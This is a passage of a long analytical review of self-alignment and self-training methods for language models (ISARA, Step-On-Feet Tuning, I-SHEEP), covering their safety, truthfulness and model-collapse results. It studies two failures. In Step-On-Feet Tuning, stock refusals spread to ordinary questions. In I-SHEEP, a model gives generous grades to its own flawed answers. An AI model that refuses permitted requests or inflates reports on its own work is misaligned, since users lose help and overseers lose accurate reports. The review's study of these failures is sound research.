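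Another test prompt mentions giving a homeless man food that had been in the fridge for over a week. OPT-6.7B with retrieved examples pointed out that the food was not safe to eat. After ISARA, the same model gave a longer, polite answer that praised the user's kindness and listed other ways to help homeless people, but didn't mention that the food was unsafe.

### Other harms, helpfulness and truthfulness

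LLaMA-7B models trained on one kind of harm also gave fewer harmful answers on the other two. This transfer is useful, but the three kinds of harm are similar. A model that has learned to object to racist remarks needs little change to object to offensive ones. Guo and colleagues did not test transfer to less similar kinds of harm in BeaverTails.

The ISARA paper measured helpfulness with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to predict how helpful people would find an answer. ISARA did not lower the scores. But the paper doesn't describe a separate set of harmless questions, so the evaluation might have missed a model that had started refusing them, for example by declining to explain why bread goes stale in the fridge.

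The trained model scored clearly lower on truthfulness than its prompted base model. Guo and colleagues took 64 questions from TruthfulQA, paired each with its best reference answer, and ran ISARA on these pairs. They scored each answer by its ROUGE-L overlap with the closest true reference minus its overlap with the closest false one, so a positive score means the wording was closer to a true answer.

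| Model | Base model | Seeds only | ISARA | Retrieved prompt | Random prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −7.56 | −6.15 | +3.82 | +5.21 | −3.92 |
| OPT-6.7B | −7.82 | −10.77 | −5.88 | +1.83 | −4.53 |

ISARA again beat training on the seeds. But using retrieved examples without any training beat ISARA for both models, and for OPT even random examples beat it. After ISARA, OPT's answers were still closer to the false references than to the true ones.

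Retrieval had a much larger effect here than on safety, adding 9 points over random examples for LLaMA and 6 for OPT. One question was which blood type makes the best chief executives. LLaMA answered "Type O" with random examples and "There is no best blood type for CEOs" with retrieved ones. The retrieved pairs may have included other popular myths with answers that begin "There is no". If so, part of the gain comes from wording, because the score compares words. Part may also be a real improvement, because a model that has begun "There is no" is unlikely to finish by endorsing the myth.

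For general instructions, Guo and colleagues used 64 of AlpacaEval's tasks as seeds and tested LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B on the rest, with GPT-4 as judge. They left out the OPT models because these did badly on the task. ISARA won more comparisons than training on the seeds alone and than either kind of prompting. Answer length could explain some of this, but the paper reports no lengths. The paper prints one sample, in which the task is to analyse the camerawork in *Dead Poets Society*. LLaMA trained on the seeds repeated a single sentence until it ran out of space. LLaMA after ISARA wrote a fluent, complete paragraph about scenes that aren't in the film, including one in which two of the schoolboys fall in love. A judge would be right to prefer the second answer, but training on it would teach a model to invent scenes.

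### Retrieved or random demonstrations

Guo and colleagues compared retrieved and random examples only as prompts for the base model. They never ran the whole loop with random examples, so their results don't show how much retrieval contributed to the trained models. Research on prompting provides some evidence, though most of it concerns other tasks.

ISARA's retrieval step follows *In-Context Alignment* (2023), which made a base version of Llama 2 act as a chat assistant without any training. For each user's question, it retrieved demonstrations from a pool of 9,716 prompts with answers from an OpenAI model. ISARA's pool has only 64 examples, so even the closest match may have little in common with the question.

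The nearest evidence on safety comes from Meade, Gella and colleagues' *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023). They gave OPT, LLaMA and Vicuna models up to ten sample conversations from a pool of 42,000, each showing a good response to an offensive remark. Retrieved conversations produced safer replies than random ones when the test remarks came from the same dataset as the pool. When the remarks came from a different dataset, the results varied more, and retrieval by matching words did not clearly beat random choice. Retrieval by embeddings, the kind ISARA uses, did best in both settings.

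In the same experiments, having some demonstrations made a large difference. On the second dataset, ten retrieved conversations raised the share of safe replies from OPT-6.7B from 58% to 78%, and Meade and colleagues still saw substantial gains when they cut the whole pool to ten conversations. Swapping the safe replies among the demonstrations, so that many replies answered the wrong remark, did not worsen the results. They suggest that the model may be picking up a surface pattern for responding to unsafe remarks. That would explain why random examples do so well in ISARA's safety tests and so badly on TruthfulQA, where imitating the style of a good answer is not enough.

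Demonstrations make a model's replies less varied. Meade and colleagues measured the overlap between a model's replies to different remarks, where a higher score means more repetition. OPT-30B scored 5.6 without demonstrations, 13.1 with random ones and 12.3 with those retrieved by embeddings. A loop that trains on such replies would start from text more uniform than the model's usual output.

The content of the examples can matter more than how closely they match the question. Lin and colleagues compared three carefully written, fixed examples with examples retrieved from a pool of 800,000 instruction-and-answer pairs. On a five-point safety scale, Llama-2-7B scored 1.97 with plain fixed examples, 2.17 with retrieved ones and 4.29 with the three careful ones. Retrieval raised helpfulness much more, from 3.32 to 3.98. The careful examples also came with a general instruction to be honest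 and harmless, which may explain part of their advantage. Still, retrieval added very little to safety, presumably because few pairs in the pool showed a good refusal.

Only one of the three carefully written examples concerns a harmful request, from someone who wants to torture a friend over stolen money. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) replaced the set with examples from GPT-4 and found that safety scores were 1.11 points lower in one comparison. It attributes the original set's advantage to the phrasing of the answer to that request, which refuses clearly and then offers reasonable suggestions. Lin and colleagues had tried a different set of their own on a stronger model, Mistral-7B, and safety did not change. Small models seem to depend more on an example's exact wording, and Guo and colleagues designed ISARA for small models.

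Retrieval usually helps on ordinary language tasks. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that many studies found similar demonstrations better than random ones, though nobody yet knows why. The size of the advantage depends on the pool. *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022) used pools of 100 examples, close to ISARA's 64. Retrieving similar examples from a randomly chosen pool improved scores on three tasks by 2.0, 3.6 and 3.4 points over drawing them at random. When the pool was chosen to cover the range of the task, the gains were 8.2, 11.4 and 15.8 points. Guo and colleagues sampled their seeds at random. Retrieval might have helped them much more if they had chosen 64 seeds that covered each kind of harm more evenly.

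The advantage of similar demonstrations also shrinks as the prompt includes more of them. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) tested a small GPT-2 model on a financial text classification task. With one demonstration, accuracy was 68.4% for a similar example and 58.3% for a random one, but with five, random examples did slightly better. According to *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025), random demonstrations are nearly as effective as similar ones when a prompt contains many. Current models accept far longer prompts than LLaMA-7B could, so a developer repeating ISARA today could put all 64 seeds in every prompt and skip retrieval.

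Close matches can even hurt performance. In *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower (by under 3 points) on questions about long documents when given the most similar examples than when given random or dissimilar ones. The paper suggests that the model copied the example's answer, which was usually wrong for the new question.

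Over repeated rounds, copying would also carry errors from one round into the next. Suppose round one produces the false explanation that the fridge makes bread stale by drying it out, and that this is one of 215 pairs in $D_1$. If the algorithm chose demonstrations at random, the pair would appear in two or three of round two's 512 answer prompts, mostly beside questions unrelated to bread. With retrieval, it appears whenever it is the nearest match, so it appears beside most new questions about bread, where the model is most likely to copy it, and hardly any others. Retrieval repeats correct pairs in the same way, so it makes the outcome depend more heavily on how accurate the first round was.

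### How far 64 seeds can stretch

Guo and colleagues measure data growth by a scaling ratio, the number of generated pairs divided by the number of seeds. For LLaMA-7B, the ratio in the safety tests averaged 6.7, or about 430 pairs, which they call impressive. The headline safety results match the figures for round two, and if the pairs came from those two rounds, about 42% of 1,024 attempts passed the filter. Going by the ratios, five of the six safety runs produced fewer than 462 pairs. They therefore never reached a fourth round, which requires keeping at least 154 pairs in each of the first three. The paper reports nothing beyond round two, so we can't tell from it whether ISARA would eventually decline, as *Step-On-Feet Tuning* did.

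The filter is meant to keep the questions varied, but Guo and colleagues never measured whether it did. Its overlap rule is looser than Self-Instruct's because it compares a new question only with those in the prompt, not the whole pool, so a close paraphrase of a question from earlier in the round could pass. Such paraphrases are more likely because the model writes questions using beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each step and normally gives the same output for the same prompt. Most of the variety therefore has to come from changing the demonstrations.

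*TuneShift-KD* (2026) reports this problem in a related method, where a base model writes new prompts after seeing a few examples. It found very little variation from one iteration to the next, even with the same models as the original work and a similar prompt. It switched to GPT-4o to write the prompts, which solves the problem but means that the model no longer supplies its own data.

Another remedy is to retrieve from outside the seed set. In *Retrieval-Augmented Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Domain Tasks*, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2024) started with 10, 30 or 100 question-and-answer pairs about Covid-19, privacy policies or technical support. For each seed, they retrieved similar material from large public datasets, and a chat version of Llama 2 used it to write new pairs. They then trained a smaller model on the seeds and the new pairs.

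The table gives the average score across the three subjects, where higher is better.

| Training data | 10 seeds | 30 seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 23.7 | 34.9 | 44.3 |
| Seeds and data generated from them | 42.8 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| Seeds and data generated with outside retrieval | 45.8 | 47.0 | 48.2 |

With 10 seeds, data generated from the seeds alone nearly doubled the score. With 100 seeds, such data added nothing, while outside retrieval still helped. Relevance mattered too. When Seo and colleagues replaced both retrieval steps with random choices, the score for technical support fell from 44.4 to 30.4. The choice of source passage for each new question mattered more than the choice of demonstrations. ISARA has no source passages and can retrieve only its seeds and its own earlier output, so its retrieval can make better use of what the seeds contain but can't add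 to it.

These were factual questions, and alignment may be more forgiving because one good refusal applies to many harmful requests. ISARA's large gains over training on the seeds alone suggest this. But those gains come from models released in 2022 and 2023, which had a lot of room for improvement. When Lin and colleagues gave Mistral-7B their three fixed examples, it scored 4.92 out of 5 for safety without any fine-tuning. With a base model like that, retrieval or a second round could barely raise the score on this kind of test.

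There seems to be no published replication of ISARA, and later work has mostly changed the parts that made it distinctive. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats expanding a small seed set as an established family of methods. It also describes Self-Alignment Optimization, a newer system that needs no human-written prompts. The model plays a range of characters to produce varied prompts and answers, judges the results itself, and trains on its own preferences. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) brings back written rules. The model writes a guideline for a new type of attack, revises it after seeing its own errors, and then trains to follow the guideline without being shown it.

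*STAR-S* (2026) also uses repeated rounds, training models to reason about safety rules over three of them. Each round takes 5,000 new prompts from an existing collection of attempts to make models misbehave, so the variety of the questions doesn't depend on the model. A separate safety classifier, WildGuard, then checks the content of the generated data, which ISARA's filter doesn't do. From the second round on, the training data also includes 1,000 general examples from round one to preserve the model's other abilities. This method needs a large supply of prompts and a trained judge, both of which Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid.

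## Step-On-Feet Tuning: gains in early rounds, decline in later ones

ISARA's published results stop after two rounds. *Step-On-Feet Tuning*, by Haoyu Wang and 11 colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University and Tencent, ran a similar loop for up to seven rounds. In the first version, posted in February 2024, a month after ISARA, they wrote that their results eased doubts about model collapse. By the final version, in June, they described a collapse in the later rounds and had added two explanations for it and a test for when to stop.

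### The procedure

Step-On-Feet Tuning builds on SELF-ALIGN, the method behind Dromedary, and keeps its 16 written principles. The base model was LLaMA-2-7B. The researchers randomly sampled 7,500 prompts from the collection used for Dromedary-2 and divided them evenly among the rounds, so no prompt appears in more than one round.

In round $k$, the model $M_{k-1}$ answers the prompts in its share, $P_k$. Before each prompt it sees the principles and a set $S$ of four demonstrations, which the algorithm draws at random from a pool of 48 for every batch. Fine-tuning then minimises

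$$L_k(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_k,\; y \sim p_{\theta_{k-1}}(\cdot \mid x, S)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ starts from $\theta_{k-1}$, the weights of the model that wrote the answers. In a single pass, the base model would write all 7,500 answers and train on them once. Unlike ISARA's loss, this one has no term for the seeds. The 48 demonstrations therefore affect the model only through the answers that it writes after seeing them.

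About half the demonstrations came from human annotators and half from ChatGPT, and people then revised them all. Even after revision, one demonstration is a recipe for vanilla cake that uses no sugar or butter and never tells the reader to bake it. Each batch uses four demonstrations drawn from the 48, so each demonstration appears in about one batch in twelve, in every round.

### How stock refusals spread

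The researchers introduced the pool because an earlier attempt, which ran three rounds with SELF-ALIGN's five fixed demonstrations, had gone wrong. They counted two of the five as stock refusals, and by the third round most of the model's answers were stock refusals too. Asked how to build a wooden enclosure for guinea pigs, the model replied that it lacked "specific information about guinea pig enclosures" and requested more details. It gave the same reply, with the topic changed, to questions about medical website titles and space missions. When a user introduced himself as Carlos, it replied that it lacked information about "every person in the world", a phrase from the demonstration in which someone asks who Zhiqing Sun is.

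| Demonstrations | Share that are refusals | Refusals after one pass | Refusals after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, fixed | 40% (2 of 5) | 37.5% | 60.4% |
| Four drawn from a pool of 48 | 10.4% (5 of 48) | – | 23.4% |

After one round with the fixed demonstrations, the model's refusal rate was about the same as the share of refusals in the demonstrations. After three rounds, it was one and a half times as high. Using the pool greatly reduced refusals, but the final rate was still more than twice the share of refusals in the pool. The researchers acknowledge that the pool lessened the problem but didn't remove its cause.

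The paper's explanation is that simple demonstrations are easier to learn. A stock refusal fits almost any question and its wording hardly changes, so hundreds of copies in the training data all raise the probability of the same tokens. Training on a good answer about guinea pigs has much less effect on how the model answers a question about sailing. Once $M_1$ refuses more readily, it also generates more refusals in the training data for $M_2$.

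The amount of amplification depends on how refusals are counted. SELF-ALIGN's published prompt contains a third demonstration that begins "As an AI language model", about who will be president of the United States in 2025. The researchers seem to have left it out when they counted two refusals in five, yet a revised version of it is one of the five refusals in their pool. If it counts as a refusal in both places, the fixed demonstrations were 60% refusals, and three rounds of training brought the model up to that share but not beyond it. The pool's 10.4% is also a questionable baseline, because when four demonstrations are drawn from the 48, about 37% of batches contain at least one refusal, which is more than the final refusal rate of 23.4%.

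The strongest evidence of amplification is the rise from 37.5% to 60.4%, because the demonstrations were the same in both cases. Some of those refusals will have been correct, since SELF-ALIGN's prompts deliberately include questions that a model can't answer, but a model can answer questions about guinea pig enclosures.

Changing the demonstrations had a large effect on written answers even without repeated rounds. In a single pass, the pool raised the model's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades written answers out of 10, from 2.89 to 3.97. On the 80 questions of Vicuna Bench, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the fixed-demonstration model by 45 to 32, with three ties. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, rising from 0.403 to 0.408 on TruthfulQA and from 0.701 to 0.705 on the HHH test. Multiple-choice tests measure which of the given answers a model assigns the highest probability,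 so they can't detect that the model would have refused if it had to write its own answer.

### Three, five and seven rounds

The researchers ran the loop for three, five and seven rounds in separate runs. Each run divided the same 7,500 prompts evenly among its rounds, so a round had 2,500 prompts in the shortest run, 1,500 in the next and about 1,070 in the longest. Longer runs trained on the same number of prompts but more often replaced the model that wrote the answers.

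They also did each run in two ways, with the prompts either in random order or sorted from easy to hard. Their idea was that an early model answers hard questions badly, so it is better to leave those for a later model. As the measure of difficulty they used perplexity, which for an answer of $N$ tokens is

$$\text{Perplexity}(w) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/N}$$

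The base model answered every prompt once, and the researchers sorted the prompts by the perplexity of those answers, lowest first. Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token of its answer a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. It measures how confident the model is, not whether the answer is right. A prompt that gets a stock refusal would probably rank as easy, because the refusal is highly predictable.

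The table shows the accuracy of the final model in each run. The single-pass model used the same pool.

| Run | HHH, random order | HHH, easy to hard | TruthfulQA, random order | TruthfulQA, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.705 | – | 0.408 | – |
| Three rounds | 0.701 | 0.710 | 0.431 | 0.449 |
| Five rounds | 0.671 | 0.715 | 0.455 | 0.456 |
| Seven rounds | 0.679 | 0.710 | 0.448 | 0.474 |

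TruthfulQA accuracy rose in every run, and within each run it rose in almost every round. An increase from 0.408 to 0.455 is about 38 more correct choices out of 817. This is the paper's best evidence that repeated rounds can do more than a single pass with the same prompts.

The overall HHH score did not improve. Without sorting, it fell from 0.705 after one pass to 0.671 after five rounds, even though TruthfulQA rose in the same run. The drop amounts to only about eight of the test's 200-odd comparisons, five of them in the miscellaneous "other" category, and the score was still 0.706 after four rounds. The results are therefore weak evidence of harm and no evidence of a gain.

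In all six pairs of final scores, the run with sorted prompts did better. The gain on TruthfulQA after five rounds was one question, and the others ranged from about two comparisons on HHH to 21 questions on TruthfulQA. In the five-round and seven-round runs, the first-round models have identical scores with and without sorting, on TruthfulQA and in every HHH category, which would be a surprising coincidence if they had trained on different prompts. Perhaps the sorted runs reused the first model from the unsorted ones, in which case sorting took effect only from the second round.

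Sorting made little consistent difference on tests of written answers. After five rounds, the sorted run scored 4.04 on MT-Bench and the unsorted run 3.98. GPT-4 also compared each run's answers to 101 AlpacaEval prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The sorted run won 45.5% of these comparisons and the unsorted run 47.5%, a difference of two prompts.

Much of the improvement came from the pool. A single pass with the pool scored 3.97 on MT-Bench, and five unsorted rounds scored only 0.01 higher. On Vicuna Bench, the five-round model had 46 wins and 32 losses, compared with 45 wins and 32 losses for the single-pass model, apparently against the same opponent. Only AlpacaEval shows a clear benefit from the extra rounds. The win rate there rose from about 32% to 47.5%, passing the 38.6% of AlpaGasus-2, a LLaMA-2-7B model fine-tuned on 9,000 examples selected from Alpaca's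 data with ChatGPT's help.

### Decline on written answers

MT-Bench scores after each round, for the sorted runs, show the decline most clearly.

| After round | Three-round run | Five-round run | Seven-round run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.15 | 4.33 | 4.26 |
| 2 | 4.18 | 4.42 | 4.52 |
| 3 | 3.70 | 4.30 | 4.41 |
| 4 | – | 4.20 | 4.27 |
| 5 | – | 4.04 | 4.30 |
| 6 | – | – | 3.43 |
| 7 | – | – | 3.71 |

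All three runs peaked on MT-Bench after the second round, and two finished below the single-pass model's 3.96. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each with a follow-up, so the smaller changes may be noise, but the longest run's drop from 4.30 to 3.43 is hard to attribute to noise. Over the same two final rounds, that run's TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 0.447 to 0.474, so multiple-choice scores alone would have given no reason to stop.

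The researchers settled on five rounds as the best number, but their results don't clearly support that. Two rounds scored better on MT-Bench in every run, while seven scored better on AlpacaEval, where the final win rates of the sorted runs were 41.6% after three rounds, 45.5% after five and 50.5% after seven. Although both tests use the same judge, they give opposite results on whether the seven-round model is better than the single-pass one. MT-Bench includes reasoning questions and follow-ups, which may expose weaknesses that the AlpacaEval prompts don't, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether this explains the difference.

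It is also unclear whether the number of rounds caused the decline. The three-round run fell in round three and the seven-round run in round six, so the decline did not follow a fixed number of rounds. In all three sorted runs, the lowest score came while the model was training on the last third of the 7,500 prompts, which were the ones the base model had answered with least confidence. Poor answers to these hard prompts could have caused the decline. However, the unsorted five-round run finished at 3.98, close to the sorted five-round run, so the order of the prompts probably doesn't fully explain it.

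### The data processing inequality

One of the researchers' two explanations comes from information theory. Suppose $X$ is whatever the model is supposed to learn, such as which answers are correct, and $Z_k$ is the weights of $M_k$. The mutual information $I(X;Z_k)$ measures how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about $X$. If each model learns only from text that its predecessor wrote, the variables form a chain:

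$$X \to Z_{k-1} \to D_k \to Z_k$$

The data processing inequality then gives

$$I(X;Z_k) \le I(X;Z_{k-1})$$

The proof is short. The information that both models together carry about $X$ can be split in two ways:

$$I(X;Z_{k-1}) + I(X;Z_k \mid Z_{k-1}) = I(X;Z_k) + I(X;Z_{k-1} \mid Z_k)$$

The second term on the left is zero because the new model depends on $X$ only through the old one. The last term on the right can't be negative, so $I(X;Z_k)$ can't exceed $I(X;Z_{k-1})$. The result still holds here, where training continues from the old weights.

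Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to self-training in general. The inequality rules out a gain, and they argue that finite samples and imperfect training will usually cause a loss. They describe a model trained repeatedly on its own verdicts about whether answers met a set of unstated criteria. The answers stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer each round until it rejected nearly all of them, even though each critique looked reasonable on its own.

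The inequality has two weaknesses as an explanation of the decline in *Step-On-Feet Tuning*. First, it sets a ceiling but doesn't predict a fall, since a loop in which every model had exactly as much knowledge as the last would satisfy it. Second, it doesn't distinguish round two from round six.

The other weakness is that the loop isn't closed. The final abstract of *Step-On-Feet Tuning* itself calls the demonstrations the only fresh data in the loop, and the principles and unused prompts come from outside as well. If $S$ now stands for all this outside material, the bound that Li and colleagues derive for such cases is

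$$I(X;Z_k) \le I(X;Z_{k-1}) + I(X;S \mid Z_{k-1})$$

The extra term is the information that the outside material adds beyond what is already in the weights $Z_{k-1}$. Since the 48 demonstrations are the same in every round, this term should shrink as the models learn from them. That is a good reason to expect the gains to level off, but not to expect MT-Bench scores to drop below those of a single pass.

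The inequality also doesn't stop a model from getting better at a task. Suppose a base model has the information that cold speeds up the recrystallisation of starch, but usually gives some other reason when asked why bread goes stale in the fridge. Training it on its own better answers adds no information about bread, but makes it answer correctly more often. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and Baraniuk (2026) found that base models can improve even by training on text they wrote without a prompt, but only when the text suits the model. A model's own text worked best, even compared with text from stronger models with different training. They conclude that such training amplifies what the model already knows.

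Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a more general objection in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Shannon's measure of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who already knows everything that follows from the data. By that standard, AlphaZero learned almost nothing beyond the rules of chess when it became superhuman by playing against itself. But when a learner has limited computing power, working something out can create information that it could not otherwise have used. A language model that reasons through an answer and then trains on the conclusion could gain in this way, although *Step-On-Feet Tuning* doesn't test whether its models did.

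The researchers use answer length as evidence for the inequality. They had the model from each round of the sorted seven-round run answer 30 writing and reasoning questions ten times each, and used the average number of tokens as a proxy for information. Answers became short in the last two rounds, which also had the lowest MT-Bench scores.

Length is a poor proxy for $I(X;Z_k)$, since padding adds to it as much as content does. Answers also grew longer in the early rounds before they shrank. If length measured the model's information, that growth would violate the closed-loop inequality. Treating the demonstrations as an outside source of information would allow the increase, but then the inequality would no longer predict the later fall.

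The short answers may have a more mundane cause: sorting the prompts by perplexity. Perplexity is an average over tokens, and the opening words of an answer are often the hardest to predict, so short answers may score higher on average. If so, sorting would push prompts with short answers into the last rounds, and a model trained on them would learn to answer briefly. Measuring answer length in an unsorted run would test this.

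### Sharper output distributions

The researchers' other explanation is that each round concentrates the model's probability on answers that were already common, so unusual ones become too rare to appear in the next round's data. The spread of stock refusals looks like an example.

The sampling settings alone could produce this effect. The models generated their answers at a temperature of 0.7, which raises each token's probability to the power $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ and rescales the results to total 1. They also used a top-p threshold of 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens once the others account for 95% of the probability. Both settings favour likely tokens, and the next model is trained on the resulting answers.

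In an invented example, a model opens with a stock refusal 30% of the time and with each of seven other phrases 10% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises the refusal's share to 41%. If the next model learns those proportions exactly and samples in the same way, the share rises to 57%, then to 78% after a third round. This happens even if no answer is easier to learn than any other. In the real loop, the changing demonstrations counteract this by giving the model different patterns to follow.

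*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) shows how much the temperature matters. Srivastava fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own output for nine generations and varied the temperature used to generate that output. At 0.7, every measure of word variety fell, whether it gave more weight to rare words or to common ones. Close to a temperature of 1, the number of different words fell while the most common word became less dominant. GPT-2 was continuing passages from novels and other books, with no demonstrations, so the results may not carry over in detail to Step-On-Feet Tuning. An easy test would be to repeat the seven rounds at a temperature of 1 and see whether the decline still occurs.

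Direct measurements give the sharpening explanation only mixed support. The researchers measured the tail probability, the share of probability that a model leaves for unlikely outputs. If every round sharpened the distribution, this share should fall each time, but it doesn't fall steadily. This is evidence against the idea that the models narrow a little with every round until they fail. It doesn't rule out sharpening, because in Srivastava's experiments the rare and common ends of the distribution could change in different ways, and a single measure of the tail would miss some of that.

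### Deciding when to stop

Since the decline doesn't show up in the multiple-choice scores, the researchers put together a small set of questions to detect it. Neither part of the set needs correct answers.

The first part has ten nonsense questions, such as which colour is silent or which planet is made of cheese, each with four options. The base model gives the four options almost equal probabilities. No option is right, so if a later model strongly prefers one, the preference is probably a side effect of training and a sign that the model's output distribution has sharpened.

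The other part is 16 ordinary requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. They include questions about how the European Union works and which German rock bands are most popular. A language model ends its answer by producing a special end-of-text token, which has a probability at each point in the text. Since answers became short in the last two rounds, a rise in the probability of this token early in an answer is a natural sign of trouble.

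Going by the length measurements, such a warning would probably have come in round six, when the MT-Bench score had already dropped from 4.30 to 3.43. A developer could then have gone back to the round-five model, giving up the last gains on TruthfulQA. But MT-Bench scores had peaked three rounds before that, so the test would work better for guarding against collapse than for finding the best model.

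The test takes little compute because it requires only a few probabilities and no judge. But a developer would have to decide how large a rise should count, and a threshold is easy to choose once the outcome is known. A higher chance of ending the answer is also nearly the same as a shorter answer, so the test doesn't independently support the length measurements. It would raise a false alarm if a model became usefully concise, and it would miss a model that had learned to give wrong answers of normal length or one that repeated a sentence until it reached the length limit, as OPT-6.7B did after ISARA.

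A better test may need an outside check on the content of the answers. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes its own problems from short topic descriptions and tracks whether its answers agree with one another, but errors the model makes consistently still get into the training data. The paper leaves stopping rules that need no labelled answers to future work.

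## I-SHEEP: a model that grades its own data, tested at six sizes

I-SHEEP (Iterative Self-EnHancEmEnt Paradigm) has the model grade its own answers and trains only on those with high marks, whereas ISARA and *Step-On-Feet Tuning* never checked whether an individual answer was correct before training on it. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested I-SHEEP on six Qwen-1.5 base models from Alibaba, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The runs lasted three to six rounds.

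### The loop

Round $k$ has four steps.

1. The newest model, $M_{k-1}$, sees a few of the 175 seed tasks from Self-Instruct and writes about 10,000 new prompts.
2. The same model answers each prompt without demonstrations.
3. Simple rules remove malformed pairs. $M_{k-1}$ then grades the rest from 1 to 10, once for the quality of the answer and once for how well it follows the instruction. Pairs that score above 8 form $D_k$.
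4. Fine-tuning the original base model $M_0$ on $D_k$ produces $M_k$.

Step 2 omits the demonstrations, which were the main source of improvement in the earlier loops. In I-SHEEP, the answers are what the model would have written anyway, so any improvement has to come from the grading or from side effects of training, such as learning to answer in a consistent format.

Step 4 restarts from the base model, whereas *Step-On-Feet Tuning* continues from the previous round's model. So if $M_1$ has forgotten a fact, $M_2$ still starts with that fact intact, but it may then learn a wrong answer that $M_1$ wrote.

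Liang and colleagues published some of the graded pairs. One prompt asked the model to add parentheses to 5 + 3 × 2 to make it equal 15, and the model wrote (15.5 + 3) × 2. The model graded this answer 2 for quality, so the filter would have removed it, but 9 for following the instruction, although the answer changes one of the numbers. Neither grade reflects that the task is impossible.

### Model size and the number of useful rounds

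IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. The table shows the percentage of IFEval's 541 prompts on which each model followed every instruction, under the stricter of two scoring rules.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 15.5 | 16.3 | 13.7 | – | – | – |
| 4B | 19.4 | 19.8 | 18.9 | – | – | – |
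| 7B | 28.5 | 30.1 | 29.2 | – | – | – |
| 14B | 28.8 | 30.9 | 30.1 | – | – | – |
| 32B | 33.5 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 33.8 | – | – |
| 72B | 35.7 | 37.3 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 42.3 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models up to 14B can improve for two rounds, the 32B model for three and the 72B model for five. The scores do peak at those rounds, but most of the differences are tiny. Between rounds one and two, the 4B model gained two prompts and the 14B model gained eleven. The 32B model gained two in round three. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain all of these gains. Chance is much less likely to explain the 72B model's gain of 48 prompts between rounds one and five.

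The number of useful rounds also depends on the test. On AlpacaEval, the 14B model's win rate was 4.8%, then 6.3%, then 7.3%, and was still rising when the researchers stopped. The results support the claim that the largest model gained most from repetition, but not the exact number of useful rounds for each size.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, ran a similar loop on the four largest of these base models, using school mathematics problems with known answers. The benefit of self-checking fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. In single-round tests across several model families, larger models gained more from checking their own work, relative to their room for improvement. Perhaps size mainly affects how much a model gains per round, and larger gains stay visible above the noise for longer. I-SHEEP also writes new prompts in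 every round, which might help its gains last.

Llama 3 70B scored 9.4%, 9.6% and 12.4% on IFEval over three rounds, lower than even the 1.8B Qwen model. Liang and colleagues present the rise as evidence that I-SHEEP works on other models. But the low scores suggest that the method depends heavily on how well a base model answers without demonstrations, since the model learns only from those answers.

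### Knowledge and programming scores

TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions, and HumanEval is a set of short programming problems scored by running the model's code. The table shows the percentage correct for the base model and after each of the first three rounds.

| Model | TriviaQA: base | 1 | 2 | 3 | HumanEval: base | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 31.2 | 19.4 | 16.9 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 11.6 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
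| 4B | 41.0 | 38.9 | 37.2 | 35.4 | 11.0 | 30.5 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| 7B | 51.0 | 45.8 | 42.8 | 40.5 | 11.0 | 45.7 | 47.6 | 45.1 |
| 14B | 57.7 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 55.3 | 17.7 | 45.7 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| 32B | 65.9 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 59.7 | 22.6 | 58.5 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 72B | 58.1 | 60.8 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 21.3 | 50.6 | 56.7 | 56.1 |

All the models up to 32B got worse at TriviaQA, and the smallest, at 1.8B, lost more than half of its score. The second 1.8B model scored lower than the first, and the third scored lower still. Every round started from the same base weights, so the decline from round to round must have come from the training data. The data probably contained more wrong answers each time, or more answers in a form that the test doesn't accept.

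A model that scores lower may still have the knowledge. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them on unrelated facts. The models soon lost most of their ability to state the invented facts, but their ability to confirm them when asked declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The 1.8B Qwen model may likewise still recognise answers it no longer produces.

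Most of the gain in programming came in the first round, when the 7B model went from 11.0% to 45.7% after training on a few thousand of its own untested answers. It can't have learned much about programming from these. More likely, it learned to write a complete program and then stop. Song and colleagues saw a similar effect in their 7B and 14B models, which started putting answers in the required format, so their accuracy rose by more than the filtering could explain. The 32B model got worse on MBPP, another programming test, falling from 47.4% to 40.6% over four rounds.

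### The 72B model, round by round

The 72B run is the longest, and its results changed abruptly in round four. The first row of the table shows a single pass in which the model trained on its own data without grading it.

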